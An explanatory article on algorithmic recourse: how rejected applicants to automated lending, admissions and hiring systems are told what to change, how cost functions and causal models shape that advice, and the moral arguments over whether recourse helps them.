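# Algorithmic Recourse: What Rejected Applicants Are Told to Change, What It Costs Them, and Whether It Helps

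## What algorithmic recourse is

Algorithmic recourse is the ability of a person rejected by an automated system to get a favourable decision by making changes within their power. The term also covers advice about which changes would achieve this. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use automated systems to sort applicants, and since the late 2010s researchers in computer science, law and philosophy have asked what rejected applicants can do next. Most of these researchers think recourse is good to offer, but a growing number argue that it can also burden, and sometimes harm, the people who receive it.

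### Features, scores and the decision boundary

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a 28-year-old software engineer who applies to a bank for a mortgage and is rejected. The bank has a list of facts about her, called features, which might include her age, income, savings, debts and how promptly she has paid in the past. A model, which is a formula that the bank or its supplier has fitted to the records of earlier borrowers, turns these features into one number, the score. The score might stand for the estimated chance that she will repay. The bank sets a threshold, and the system accepts everyone whose score reaches it and rejects everyone else.

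Each possible applicant can be plotted as a point on a chart with one axis per feature. The threshold divides the chart into accepted and rejected regions, and the border between them is the decision boundary. This boundary is a straight line when there are two features and a simple formula, but with forty features and a neural network it is a surface that nobody could draw. The engineer's point lies on the rejected side.

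A rejected loan applicant will want to know why the bank turned her down and what she can do to get the loan in the future. Karimi and colleagues make these questions more precise by asking what profile would have led to the loan and what actions would have given her that profile. The earliest work in the field concentrated on the profile.

### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her one if she earned £45,000. Both this example and the name for such a statement, a "counterfactual explanation", come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant how her data would have had to differ for the decision to be favourable, with everything else about her held constant. It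 does not describe the inside of the model, which Wachter and colleagues considered its main advantage, since a modern model may contain millions of interacting numbers that no lay person could use. They wrote during a dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have automated decisions explained. They concluded that it contains no such binding right, but that companies could still offer counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation and apply again.

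Any one rejection has many counterfactuals. If £45,000 would have been enough then presumably so would £60,000, and a smaller loan might have done as well. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that produces the wanted result. Write *x* for the applicant's real data, *x′* for the altered data, *f* for the model, *y′* for the score she needs and *d* for a measure of distance between two sets of data. The task is then to find the *x′* that minimises

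λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The squared term grows as the new score gets further from its target, *y′*, and *d* grows as the altered data get further from the person's real data. λ sets the balance between the two. In practice, a computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to *y′*.

The changes an applicant is told to make depend heavily on the choice of *d*. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school entrance exam and their race. One student had a GPA of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a predicted result below the average. They looked for the smallest change that would bring the prediction up to average. When they measured distance by squaring the changes and adding them up, the answer was an exam score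 of 20.6 and a GPA of 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. GPAs span only a few points while exam scores span dozens, so this measure treats even a huge jump in GPA as a small change. They then divided the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies among students, and added up the results without squaring them. For the same student and model, the answer became an exam score of 34.9 with no change in GPA.

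For two other students in the same experiment, the nearest counterfactuals changed both exam score and race. These students would have reached the average if they had scored higher and been white. This was an accurate description of the model and worth knowing, but it was useless as advice.

### Recourse as an optimisation problem

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines recourse as "the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a ..." by changing actionable features, which are items of data that people can change through their own actions. The number of credit cards someone holds is actionable, but age is not. Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but cannot go back to not having one.

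Their version of the task has become the standard one. Let *a* be a proposed change to the applicant's data, let *A*(*x*) be the set of all changes open to a person with data *x*, and let +1 stand for acceptance. Then

minimise cost(*a*; *x*)  subject to  *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1  and  *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

In words, the problem is to take all the points that the system accepts and this applicant can reach, and find the one that is easiest to reach from where she is now. A cost function, which scores how hard each change would be, determines which point is easiest. Ustun and colleagues require only that the function assign a cost of zero to doing nothing and never assign a lower cost to going further. The designer is otherwise free to choose the formula, and researchers have proposed many.

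There may be no change in *A*(*x*) that leads to acceptance. The applicant then faces a fixed prediction for as long as the decision-maker uses that model. For linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, Ustun and colleagues can prove that this is so in a given case. They restrict each feature to a grid of permitted values and use an integer-programming solver, which searches through combinations of discrete choices, to find either the easiest change that leads to acceptance or a proof that none exists. The earlier method of Wachter and colleagues gives no such proof, and it may miss a counterfactual that the applicant could act on.

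One recommendation is rarely enough, because the designer does not know which change would suit the applicant best. Ustun and colleagues therefore produce a list of alternatives, called a flipset, in which each item would flip the decision. Each item is a recommendation, meaning one specific set of changes for one rejected person, and the applicant needs to carry out only one. To build the list, a solver finds the easiest change, then runs again with that combination of features ruled out, until the list is long enough or no options remain. In an example using credit-card records, their most accurate model had refused credit to a person whose latest payment was $0 and who had a zero balance in only one of the past six months. A payment of $790 would have reversed the decision. So would a payment of $515 with a second month at zero balance, or four months at zero balance with no change in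 the payment.

What belongs in *A*(*x*) is partly a matter of judgement. Karimi and colleagues separate features that a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance, from features that can change only indirectly, such as a credit score. Yet *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) illustrates recourse with an applicant whose "actionable way forward" is to raise her credit score. A person can raise a credit score, but only indirectly, by paying debts on time and waiting. A rejected applicant told to "raise your credit score" therefore learns much less than one told to "pay $790 this month". Causal versions of recourse try to model how one change brings about others, which the addition in *x* + *a* ignores.

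The word "fixed" in the formula also assumes that the same rule will still apply when the applicant has made her changes and applies again. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that this assumption can fail even if the scoring model doesn't change, because when applicants compete for limited places, the threshold can shift if enough of them follow their advice.

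Methods for solving the problem have multiplied. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 of them. Some descend from Wachter's search by small steps, some descend from Ustun's use of solvers, and others look for a path towards people whom the system has already accepted. The paper calls recourse prescriptive, whereas ordinary explanations of a model are descriptive. A poor prescription can do more than confuse an applicant, because she may lose a year following it.

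### A student, two scores and a misplaced zero

A small case shows how the parts fit together. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, imagine a university that admits students on two features, their score on the SAT (a standardised admissions test) and their high-school GPA. The system accepts an applicant if

0.5 × SAT/1500 + 0.5 × GPA/3 ≥ 1

The left-hand side is the score, the 1 is the threshold, and the pairs of SAT and GPA that give exactly 1 form the decision boundary, here a straight line. A student with an SAT of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0 gets 0.4 from her SAT and 0.5 from her GPA, so she scores 0.9 and the system rejects her. She can make up the missing 0.1 by raising her SAT by 300 points to 1500 or her GPA by 0.6 to 3.6.

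The rule doesn't determine which route the university should recommend, because it measures what each feature is worth to the university, not how hard it is for the student to improve. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano assume that gaining 0.1 of GPA is as hard as gaining 10 points on the SAT, which makes a full point of GPA equivalent to 100 SAT points. The SAT route requires 300 points. They calculate the GPA route as 100 × (3.6 − 3.0) = 600 and conclude that the student would do better to retake the test. But 100 × 0.6 is 60, so on their assumption the GPA route takes one-fifth of the effort, and the university should recommend it instead.

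The slip does no damage to the philosophical argument of the paper, which does not depend on the example. It does show how sensitive the advice is. Keep the student and the rule as they are, and vary only the assumed difficulty of improving one's grades:

| 0.1 of GPA is as hard as | Cost of raising GPA by 0.6 | Cost of raising SAT by 300 | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 SAT points | 60 | 300 | GPA |
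| 50 SAT points | 300 | 300 | neither |
| 100 SAT points | 600 | 300 | SAT |

The printed figure of 600 would be right if grades were ten times harder to improve than the paper assumes. No one could detect such an error from the admissions rule, and the student could not detect it either, because she would receive the recommendation without the weights behind it. She would try to gain 300 points on a test even though, by the university's own estimate, she had an easier option.

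No single set of weights can be right for everybody. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano stress that some students do well in one-off tests and others in steady coursework, and they suggest offering several options when personal costs are unknown. In most real cases, the system will not know which kind of student it is assessing. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, goes further and treats cost as subjective, so applicants explore possible changes themselves and no universal formula ranks them.

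The set of available changes matters as much as the weights. If the student has already left school and cannot retake any courses, her GPA drops out of *A*(*x*) and raising her SAT is the only route left. A weaker applicant with an SAT of 900 and the same GPA of 3.0 scores 0.8. Raising her GPA alone would not be enough, because she would need a 4.2 and the scale stops at 4.0. With the original weights, her lowest-cost route is to raise her GPA to 4.0 and her SAT to 1000, at a cost of 100 each, or 200 in total, compared with 600 for the SAT alone. This recommendation is good on paper, but it asks a B student to get straight As and also improve her test score.

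### Appealing a decision and contesting a rule

The bank and university examples so far have assumed that the data are correct, but large files of personal data nearly always contain mistakes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use this to separate two situations that look the same in the data. One applicant has defaulted on several loans and falls short of the lender's standard. Another has repaid her loan on time and in full, but the file records a default. Only the first needs recourse in the narrow sense, which is how the field mostly uses the word. The second needs an appeal, because she is asking the lender to correct a decision based on wrong data. Giving her a plan for rebuilding her credit instead would harm her further.

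A lender cannot tell from the file alone whether its data about an applicant are wrong, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a notice listing the changes that would have led to acceptance. An applicant who believes that the list already describes her can appeal to a named authority, and anyone else has until a stated date to make the changes and reapply. The proposal is sensible and takes little effort, because a single counterfactual can serve both purposes. "At £45,000 we would have made you an offer" gives a target to someone who earns £30,000 and evidence of an error to someone who earns £46,000. Wachter and colleagues emphasized this second use. Under the GDPR people may have inaccurate data corrected, but companies need not tell them which data a decision depended on. Without a counterfactual, a person might have to check tens of thousands of entries to find the one that led to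 her rejection.

An appeal still takes the rule for granted, but sometimes the file is accurate and the rule is the problem. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a résumé-screening tool, drawn from a real case, that favoured applicants who were named Jared or had played lacrosse in high school. If such a tool rejects a man named Peter, he technically has recourse, because he can legally change his name. He has no grounds for appeal on the facts, since the file has his name right. He ought to be able to object that a name should not count, but no entry in *A*(*x*) corresponds to that objection.

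Counterfactuals can also help reveal discrimination, within limits. When the explanations for those law students included a change of race, they showed that the prediction for those students depended on race, which is a reason to suspect discrimination but not proof that anyone broke the law. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. A recourse method restricted to actionable features will never include a change of race, so the restriction that makes its advice usable also removes a clue that the applicant could have used to challenge the rule.

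Recent writers group these challenges under the term "contestability". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to change a past one. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), contestability matters at least as much as recourse, ethically and legally, but has received far less technical attention, mainly because nobody had given it a clear formal definition. That diagnosis is plausible, since recourse can be stated in one line as a minimisation problem, which is a kind of problem computer scientists are good at solving. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that recourse usually begins after somebody else has fixed the target, such as credit, admission or a job, so the applicant can look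 for a way to reach the target but has no say in what it is.

### Beneficial or harmful to whom, and compared with what

These distinctions matter in judging whether recourse is a good thing, because the remedies differ in who does the work. If the engineer appeals successfully, the bank corrects its file. If she gets the rule changed, the bank rebuilds its model, and other applicants also benefit. If she takes up recourse, she does the work herself and the bank changes nothing. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* finds the same pattern in the technical literature on advice that stays good over time, where the usual formulation leaves the individual with the whole burden of keeping the advice valid. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) objects to general assumptions about what people can change, because such assumptions may present structural constraints as personal shortcomings.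 Venkatasubramanian and Alfano had already asked whether the people who need recourse most often might also have the least time, money and energy to use it. They answer that one can relieve hardship and improve recourse at the same time.

Lenders and other applicants also have a stake in recourse. A lender gains if its advice turns a bad risk into a good one, and loses if applicants merely learn to look like good risks. In the second case, the borrower may lose too. Ustun and colleagues, who invented flipsets, caution that a flipset may harm a person by helping her get a loan she still cannot repay. Other applicants can lose their places to those who followed the advice.

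Lenders in the United States must already give the main reasons for refusing credit. Often these amount to reason codes, a short ranked list of the features that counted most, with no instructions on what to change. A flipset looks helpful compared with reason codes or no explanation, but much less so compared with a corrected file, a fairer rule, or a loan that the bank could safely have granted in the first place. Anyone who claims that recourse helps or harms people therefore has to specify which people, and what would have happened to them without it.

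## The argument that people are owed recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, a computer scientist and a philosopher, make the fullest moral case for recourse. They begin with the example of someone who wants to visit Hawaii next year. She may take a training course, use the certificate to get a second job, and save for the ticket. The plan makes sense only if she can trust that the course will earn her the certificate and that inflation won't destroy her savings. They call the capacity to carry out plans like this "temporally extended agency", and they regard it and the trust behind it as essential parts of a good life.

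Their argument has four steps:

1. A good life requires the ability to make and carry out long-term plans.
2. In modern societies many steps in those plans depend on decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies, and some of those decisions will go against the planner.
3. People can reasonably plan only if they can expect to get unfavourable decisions reversed.
4. Secure access to ways of reversing decisions is therefore valuable, over and above any single reversal.

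Venkatasubramanian and Alfano illustrate the second step with a person who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to take care of her family. The lender sees one application for a modest sum, but if it refuses, she can't get the car, the job or the means to support her family.

### How much one setback can cost

The argument is mainly about people with little to fall back on. Social scientists call it "precarity" when a small shock can make someone lose their home, job or health care. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Bankrate survey in which only 41% of American adults could cover an unexpected $500 from their existing finances, and a Federal Reserve report that 46% could not meet a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. They also cite figures from New Jersey, which often suspends driving licences for reasons unrelated to safe driving.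 Of the people who lost their licences, 42% reported losing their jobs. Of those, 45% could not find another, and 88% of those who did find one earned less.

The figures come from Carnegie (2007), *Driver's License Suspensions, Impacts and Fairness Study*. In December 2004 the research team mailed a questionnaire to 5,000 drivers with a current or past suspension, and 380 replied, which is under 8%. Drivers whom a suspension had badly hurt may have been more likely to answer, so the share among all suspended drivers could be quite different from the 42% among those who replied. The breakdown by income comes from the same small sample, but it bears more directly on precarity. Among respondents with household incomes under $30,000, 64% lost their jobs, compared with 17% of those with incomes over $100,000.

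New Jersey also complicates the case for recourse. Drivers whose licences were suspended over an unpaid fine or surcharge could usually see that paying would reverse the decision, so they would have learned nothing new from a letter recommending payment. But interest and penalties accrued on late debts, as Carnegie notes, and made drivers less likely ever to pay and get their licences back. The figures support the second step of the argument well, but they don't show that advice on what to change would have helped.

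### Recourse as a robust good

The fourth step is that secure access to reversals is worth more than the reversals themselves. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who compares friendship with favour. Anyone might do you a favour today, but a friend would still do you favours if you lost your money or moved to another town. Pettit calls friendship a robust good because it provides a simpler benefit, favour, both in actual circumstances and in a range of possible ones. Honesty provides truth-telling in the same way, and respect provides non-interference.

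On this account, a single reversed decision is like a single favour. The robust good is being able to get any bad decision reversed and knowing that you can, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call "enjoying recourse". Institutions, like friends, can supply robust goods. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a fail-safe nuclear reactor, whose layers of safeguards protect people from radiation even when a part breaks or an operator makes a mistake.

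Recourse can benefit people who never use it. Even if the software engineer gets her mortgage on the first attempt, knowing beforehand that she could recover from a refusal would let her accept a job in a new city before the bank replied. In a 2023 summary of Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's paper, Alfano writes that this guarantee is worth even more than the recommendations, because it gives people the confidence to begin plans that would otherwise look too risky.

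Whether the comparison with friendship holds depends on why people want security rather than just good odds. Pettit (2018), in *Restating the claims*, argues that the reason lies in the source of the danger. People are content to lower their risk from a virus by getting vaccinated, but they want protection against another person's will even when harm is unlikely, which is why they welcome the protection of the law among neighbours who mean well. A credit model has no will, but the bank chooses the model, sets the threshold and decides whether to honour its own advice. Pettit's reasoning applies to those choices, and on that reasoning recourse requires a guarantee that the bank cannot drop when it becomes inconvenient. A recession that makes all lenders cautious is more like the virus, and an applicant can reasonably ask only for good odds against it.

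Pettit's theory cannot show that recourse is valuable. Pettit assumes that love, honesty and respect are valuable and explains only why they must persist when circumstances change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that there are also robust ills, such as malevolence, which reliably cause harm. So the claim that recourse is worth having rests on the argument about planning, which gives it some protection from objections to Pettit. Andric (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, argues that Pettit's moral theory fails because it implies very implausible judgements about value. Someone could agree and still think that a dependable remedy is better than one lucky reversal.

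### The argument from dignity

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think Pettit's account presupposes consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its results. They offer a parallel argument from human dignity for readers who reject that view. In Kant's ethics, dignity rests on the capacities to choose one's own goals and to direct one's own life, which involve the kind of planning that recourse protects. They also cite Joseph Raz, who held that respecting dignity means treating people as able to plan their future, and Lon Fuller, who held that people should be able to understand the constraints placed on them. Telling someone what would have produced a different result is one clear way to explain a rule to her.

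This argument supports more than recourse. If people should understand the rules that constrain them, they are also entitled to know when a decision depended on race or another feature they cannot change. A list of changes they can make leaves out this information.

Recourse also supports only part of what dignity requires. James Griffin, whom Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also cite, locates dignity in the capacity to form, revise and pursue a worthwhile life, and recourse mostly helps with the pursuit. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* describes a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, while the same technology is automating the simpler programming tasks that beginners used to do. A recommendation on how to get past an employer's screening system might help the student reach the goal, but not decide whether it is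 still worth reaching. Recommendations can even work against self-direction, because a decision-maker can use them to steer what people do with their money or education (*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*).

### Does planning require a way to reverse the decision?

The third step is the most open to doubt. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss a would-be pilot whose eyesight is too poor for the job and who could qualify only through risky surgery. If she learns this at sixteen, she can train for something else and still plan her life well without getting any decision reversed. If she finds out at twenty-five, after paying for flight school, she is harmed. To avoid that harm, she needed early and reliable knowledge of the rule.

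In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) builds a related argument on a weaker premise. She defends an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to follow an institution's rules and hold it to account for errors. She holds that long-term planning is rational only if one is reasonably confident of being able to correct mistakes and no systemic unfairness stands in the way. Neither condition requires a way to reverse a correct decision, so she argues for a right to explanations based on the rules. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate schoolteachers. The city fired teachers based on the model's scores, and they could find nobody to explain why.

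The cases that make recourse look most urgent often involve mistakes. Alfano's 2023 summary opens with Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that, on his account, falsely accused nearly half a million people of welfare fraud. Those people needed an appeal, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano count as recourse in a broad sense. The argument from planning is convincing for appeals but needs more support for recourse in the narrow sense.

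Suppose the applicant for the car loan knew the rule, applied in good faith and fell slightly short. Knowing exactly why she failed won't get her to work, but she doesn't need the same lender to reverse its decision, because a second lender or a bus route would also get her there. People with such alternatives can still plan even if a refusal is permanent. But housing has no such substitute, and neither does credit in a town where every bank buys the same score, so a permanent refusal in either case closes off most of the plans a person might make. The argument for recourse is therefore much stronger for mortgages than for pilots' licences.

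Recourse may be valuable without being something that anyone owes. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in setting three conditions for a right. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano make a good case that recourse meets the first condition. To establish the second, they would have to show that individual recommendations protect planning better than published rules with a working system of appeals. They do little to estimate the burden on lenders or competing applicants, which matters for the third.

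Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right even to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. A right to recourse would require more of decision-makers, who would also have to accept applicants who followed their advice.

### The capability standard

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, assume that recourse is desirable and ask what would make it good. They find it unclear how robust goods or dignity could help a designer choose between recommendations. To guide that choice, they use the capability approach, a theory of well-being first developed by the economist Amartya Sen, which judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. A person's functionings are the things she actually does or is, such as cycling or being healthy. Her capabilities are the functionings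 she is able to achieve, so someone who could cycle to work but prefers the bus has the capability without the functioning. People with equal resources can have unequal capabilities, because illness, discrimination or climate affects what they can do with those resources.

On this view, recourse is itself a capability, the real freedom to obtain a favourable decision. So an applicant has no recourse if the only change recommended to her is one she can't really make. A bank might tell two applicants with identical files to save £3,000, when one lives rent-free with his parents and the other pays for her mother's care. A cost function based only on the files would rate the task as equally hard for both, but perhaps only the first has recourse. Social pressure can matter as much as money. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien give the example of a woman who might not see further education as open to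 her because her community would frown on it.

The same standard favours giving applicants several options that differ in useful ways. Only 16 of the 60 methods surveyed by Karimi and colleagues were designed to produce a diverse set. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien would offer options that require different amounts of time and resources, since a parent may be able to do things once the children are older that are impossible now. They would also consider which option most improves the applicant's life as a whole, so of two routes to the same loan, they would tend to favour one that also left her healthier or better educated.

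That second question can count against recourse too. Capabilities trade off against each other, and Sullivan and Verreault-Julien note that spending more on education may leave a person with less for her health. She may therefore be able to follow a recommendation and still end up able to do less overall. A lender is unlikely to detect this from a credit file. The proxies Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest for capability, such as income, education and life expectancy, would at best roughly indicate who can carry out a recommendation, and by those measures people who are already well off are the most likely to manage it.

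Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that when even the easiest route exceeds a set limit of difficulty, the system should warn the applicant that recourse is probably not feasible for her, partly so that she does not blame herself for failing. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien object that the system rarely knows enough about her to judge this, and that withholding a hard option may convince her that it is closed. The proposed warning still describes the easiest route and says that she is welcome to try it, so the two sides are closer than the objection suggests. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that counting how often applicants hit the limit would indicate where deeper reform is needed.

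### Having recourse and receiving a recommendation

An applicant can't plan around recourse she can't afford, so the argument from planning doesn't support it. Nor does the argument support recourse that a lender grants only to applicants it chooses, because nobody can count on being chosen. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano observe that unequal recourse of this kind already exists. Wealthy people hire lawyers to get rid of parking tickets, and powerful people get their sons into prestigious universities on sham athletic scholarships. They want their proposal to distribute recourse better, and a scheme that only well-off applicants could use would not do that.

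Having recourse is therefore different from receiving a recommendation, and a person can have either without the other. The engineer who gets her mortgage at once receives no recommendation, but she may have had recourse anyway. The carer whom the bank tells to save £3,000 receives a recommendation but may not have recourse. Most criticism of recourse is about recommendations, and one bad recommendation does not discredit the general good of having recourse. But the security that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value exists only if applicants could carry out the recommendations they would get and decision-makers would then approve their applications. If recommendations usually fail on either count, applicants who feel secure are mistaken, and may commit themselves to unwise plans they would otherwise have avoided.

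## The cost of acting on a recommendation

Whether an applicant could carry out a recommendation depends on how hard it would be for her, which recourse methods estimate with a cost function. A poor estimate can lead her to take the harder of two options, as in the university admissions example, or to give up when an easier one was available. The harm in these cases is the effort she wastes, and it should be compared with what she would have faced given better advice or a plainer notice, such as a list of reason codes.

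### How formulas score effort

The simplest cost function counts the features that have to change. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, trace its appeal to psychological research suggesting that people prefer explanations with fewer causes. But a count treats a $100 raise and a $100,000 raise as equally hard. A common alternative adds up the sizes of the changes, after dividing each by the range of that feature in the data so that dollars and years share a scale. If *M*ⱼ is the range of feature *j*, the cost is

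Σⱼ |*x′*ⱼ − *x*ⱼ| / *M*ⱼ

A change of category counts as 1. Tominaga and colleagues apply this formula to a list of 16 personal details, including whether someone owns their home and whether they use the Facebook app. Both have only two possible values, so buying a house and installing Facebook each count as 1.

Ustun and colleagues measure change by percentiles instead, so what matters is how far a person moves relative to everybody else. Let *Q*ⱼ(*v*) be the share of the population whose value for feature *j* is *v* or lower. One of their two formulas takes the largest shift in any single feature:

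cost = maxⱼ |*Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ) − *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)|

They designed it for auditing models. If the lowest cost open to an applicant is 0.25, then she must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more, whichever route she takes. For building flipsets they prefer a formula that adds up the changes and makes each one harder near the top of the scale:

cost = Σⱼ log [(1 − *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)) / (1 − *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ))]

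The published version inverts the fraction, which would give every increase a negative cost. With natural logarithms, moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile has a cost of 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of 0.69, more than six times as much.

These formulas can give conflicting results for the same person. Suppose a lender would accept an applicant if she raised her income from $40,000 to $60,000. It would also accept her if she raised her savings from $2,000 to $5,000 and her time in her job from two years to four. In the lender's data, incomes span $200,000, savings span $100,000 and time in a job spans 40 years. The first option would take her from the 50th to the 70th percentile of income. The second would take her from the 40th to the 55th percentile of both savings and time in a job.

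| Cost function | Get the raise | Save and wait | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 1 | 2 | Raise |
| Summed change as a share of range | 0.10 | 0.08 | Save and wait |
| Largest percentile shift | 0.20 | 0.15 | Save and wait |
| Total log-percentile shift | 0.51 | 0.58 | Raise |

The applicant is the same in every row. The largest-shift formula favours saving and waiting because it counts only the biggest change, so a third or fourth change of 15 percentiles would add nothing to the cost. None of the four formulas accounts for whether her employer would agree to the raise, which is what she would most want to know.

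The lender's choice of model also affects the cost. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, varying only a setting that pushes the model to use fewer features. The error rate barely changed, but among people who had recourse, the median cost by the largest-shift formula rose from 0.20 to 0.39. A lender that compared these models on accuracy alone could almost double that median cost without noticing.

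### Changes that bring about other changes

All four formulas treat features as independent, as if changing one left the rest where they were. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how much this can matter. In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the lender accepts anyone for whom

salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000

She scores 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which leaves her 25,000 short. If she may change only one feature while the other stays put, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people looking for a home save 30% of their salary, so that

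balance = 0.3 × salary + *u*

where *u* stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as a gift from her parents. To predict what a raise would do, first work out *u* from her present data: 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Then set the salary to its new value and recalculate the balance with the same *u*. A salary of $85,000 gives a balance of $28,000 and a score of 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, so the lender accepts her. She needs a raise of $10,000, and the ordinary counterfactual would have told her to get $25,000.

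A set of equations like this is a structural causal model. Karimi and colleagues treat each action as an intervention on the model, which fixes the feature the applicant acts on and uses the other equations to calculate the effects. Changing an effect does not change its cause, so if she sells her car and puts the money in the bank, her balance goes up but her salary does not. They prove that making the changes listed in an ordinary counterfactual will in general produce the promised profile only if the changed features have no effect on any others. This condition will rarely hold in a file that contains income, savings and debt.

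Advice that ignores how one change affects another can ask too much of applicants, and it can also fail. Suppose the applicant gets the full $25,000 raise by moving to a more expensive city, and the move takes $6,000 out of her savings. She now scores 100,000 + 5 × 19,000 = 195,000, which is lower than when she started. Ustun and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own flipsets, which show only some of the model's features. A person may make every recommended change and still be rejected because she unknowingly changed a feature that the list left out. They suggest telling applicants which other features must stay the same, or recommending slightly larger changes than the minimum as a buffer.

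Causal advice depends on getting the equations right. The 30% in the example describes home-seekers in general. If this applicant would save only 10% of any raise, an extra $10,000 of salary would add $1,000 to her balance and bring her score to 215,000, and the lender would reject her again. She would need a raise of about $16,700. If she would save none of it, she would need $25,000, the same raise as in the ordinary counterfactual. The equation also leaves out time. The extra $3,000 builds up only as she earns the higher salary, so if she reapplied in the week of her raise, she would score 210,000.

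Karimi and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of the field that records of past applicants alone cannot establish how one feature affects another, and that many methods use ordinary counterfactuals because they lack this causal knowledge. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) assumes that the causal model is only partly known and takes a probabilistic approach. A lender using this approach could tell the applicant that a $10,000 raise would probably be enough, but could not promise her the loan.

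### What the formulas leave out

Even a perfect causal model would not be enough to determine how hard a change is. Karimi and colleagues point out in their survey that the distance between two values is the same in both directions but the effort is not, since it is easier to spend $500 than to save it. A credit file also doesn't record what makes saving hard for a particular person, such as the carer whom the bank told to save £3,000.

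Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that advice of this kind, whether given as counterfactuals or reason codes, is useful only under several assumptions that people easily overlook. One is that a recommended change in the data clearly corresponds to something a person can do. Ustun and colleagues give a flipset for a 28-year-old in which one change takes the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late from one to zero. The applicant can't undo a late payment and can at best wait for it to drop off the record. Another change in the same flipset takes the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The applicant could do this by paying a bill late, but a lender would be unlikely to recommend it.

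Barocas and colleagues also question whether the distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. The percentile formulas depend on this. By default they treat a gain of one percentile as equally hard in every feature, though Ustun and colleagues let an expert adjust the weights. The number of people in a certain position is poor evidence of how hard it would be for a particular person to get there. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object that costs based on averages or percentiles favour the majority at the expense of minorities and outliers.

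Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss two features that Ustun and colleagues list as actionable: current debt and having a savings or retirement account. An American with a huge, high-interest student loan may never be able to pay it down, and United States law allows people to clear student debt through bankruptcy only in very unusual circumstances. Opening an account takes most people a morning, but an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open one. A cost function would still give both applicants a definite and possibly quite low number. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think that computer scientists should not decide alone what counts as actionable, and propose that panels of experts and affected people do so.

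Changes that are possible separately may be impossible together. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a person who could quit her job and borrow money to take a master's degree, or work overtime and pay off her debts. She could not do both, so a recommendation to get more education, spend less and repay more each month would be useless to her. Some published flipsets come close to this. One item that Ustun and colleagues generated from German credit data would require an unemployed man to find a job, find a guarantor, drop his co-applicant, increase the balance in his current account, shorten his loan by four months and borrow about half as much. To find a guarantor, he would need somebody else to agree to pay if he did not. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note that the standard formula doesn't specify whether only the applicant may carry out the changes. It also doesn't count costs to anyone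 else.

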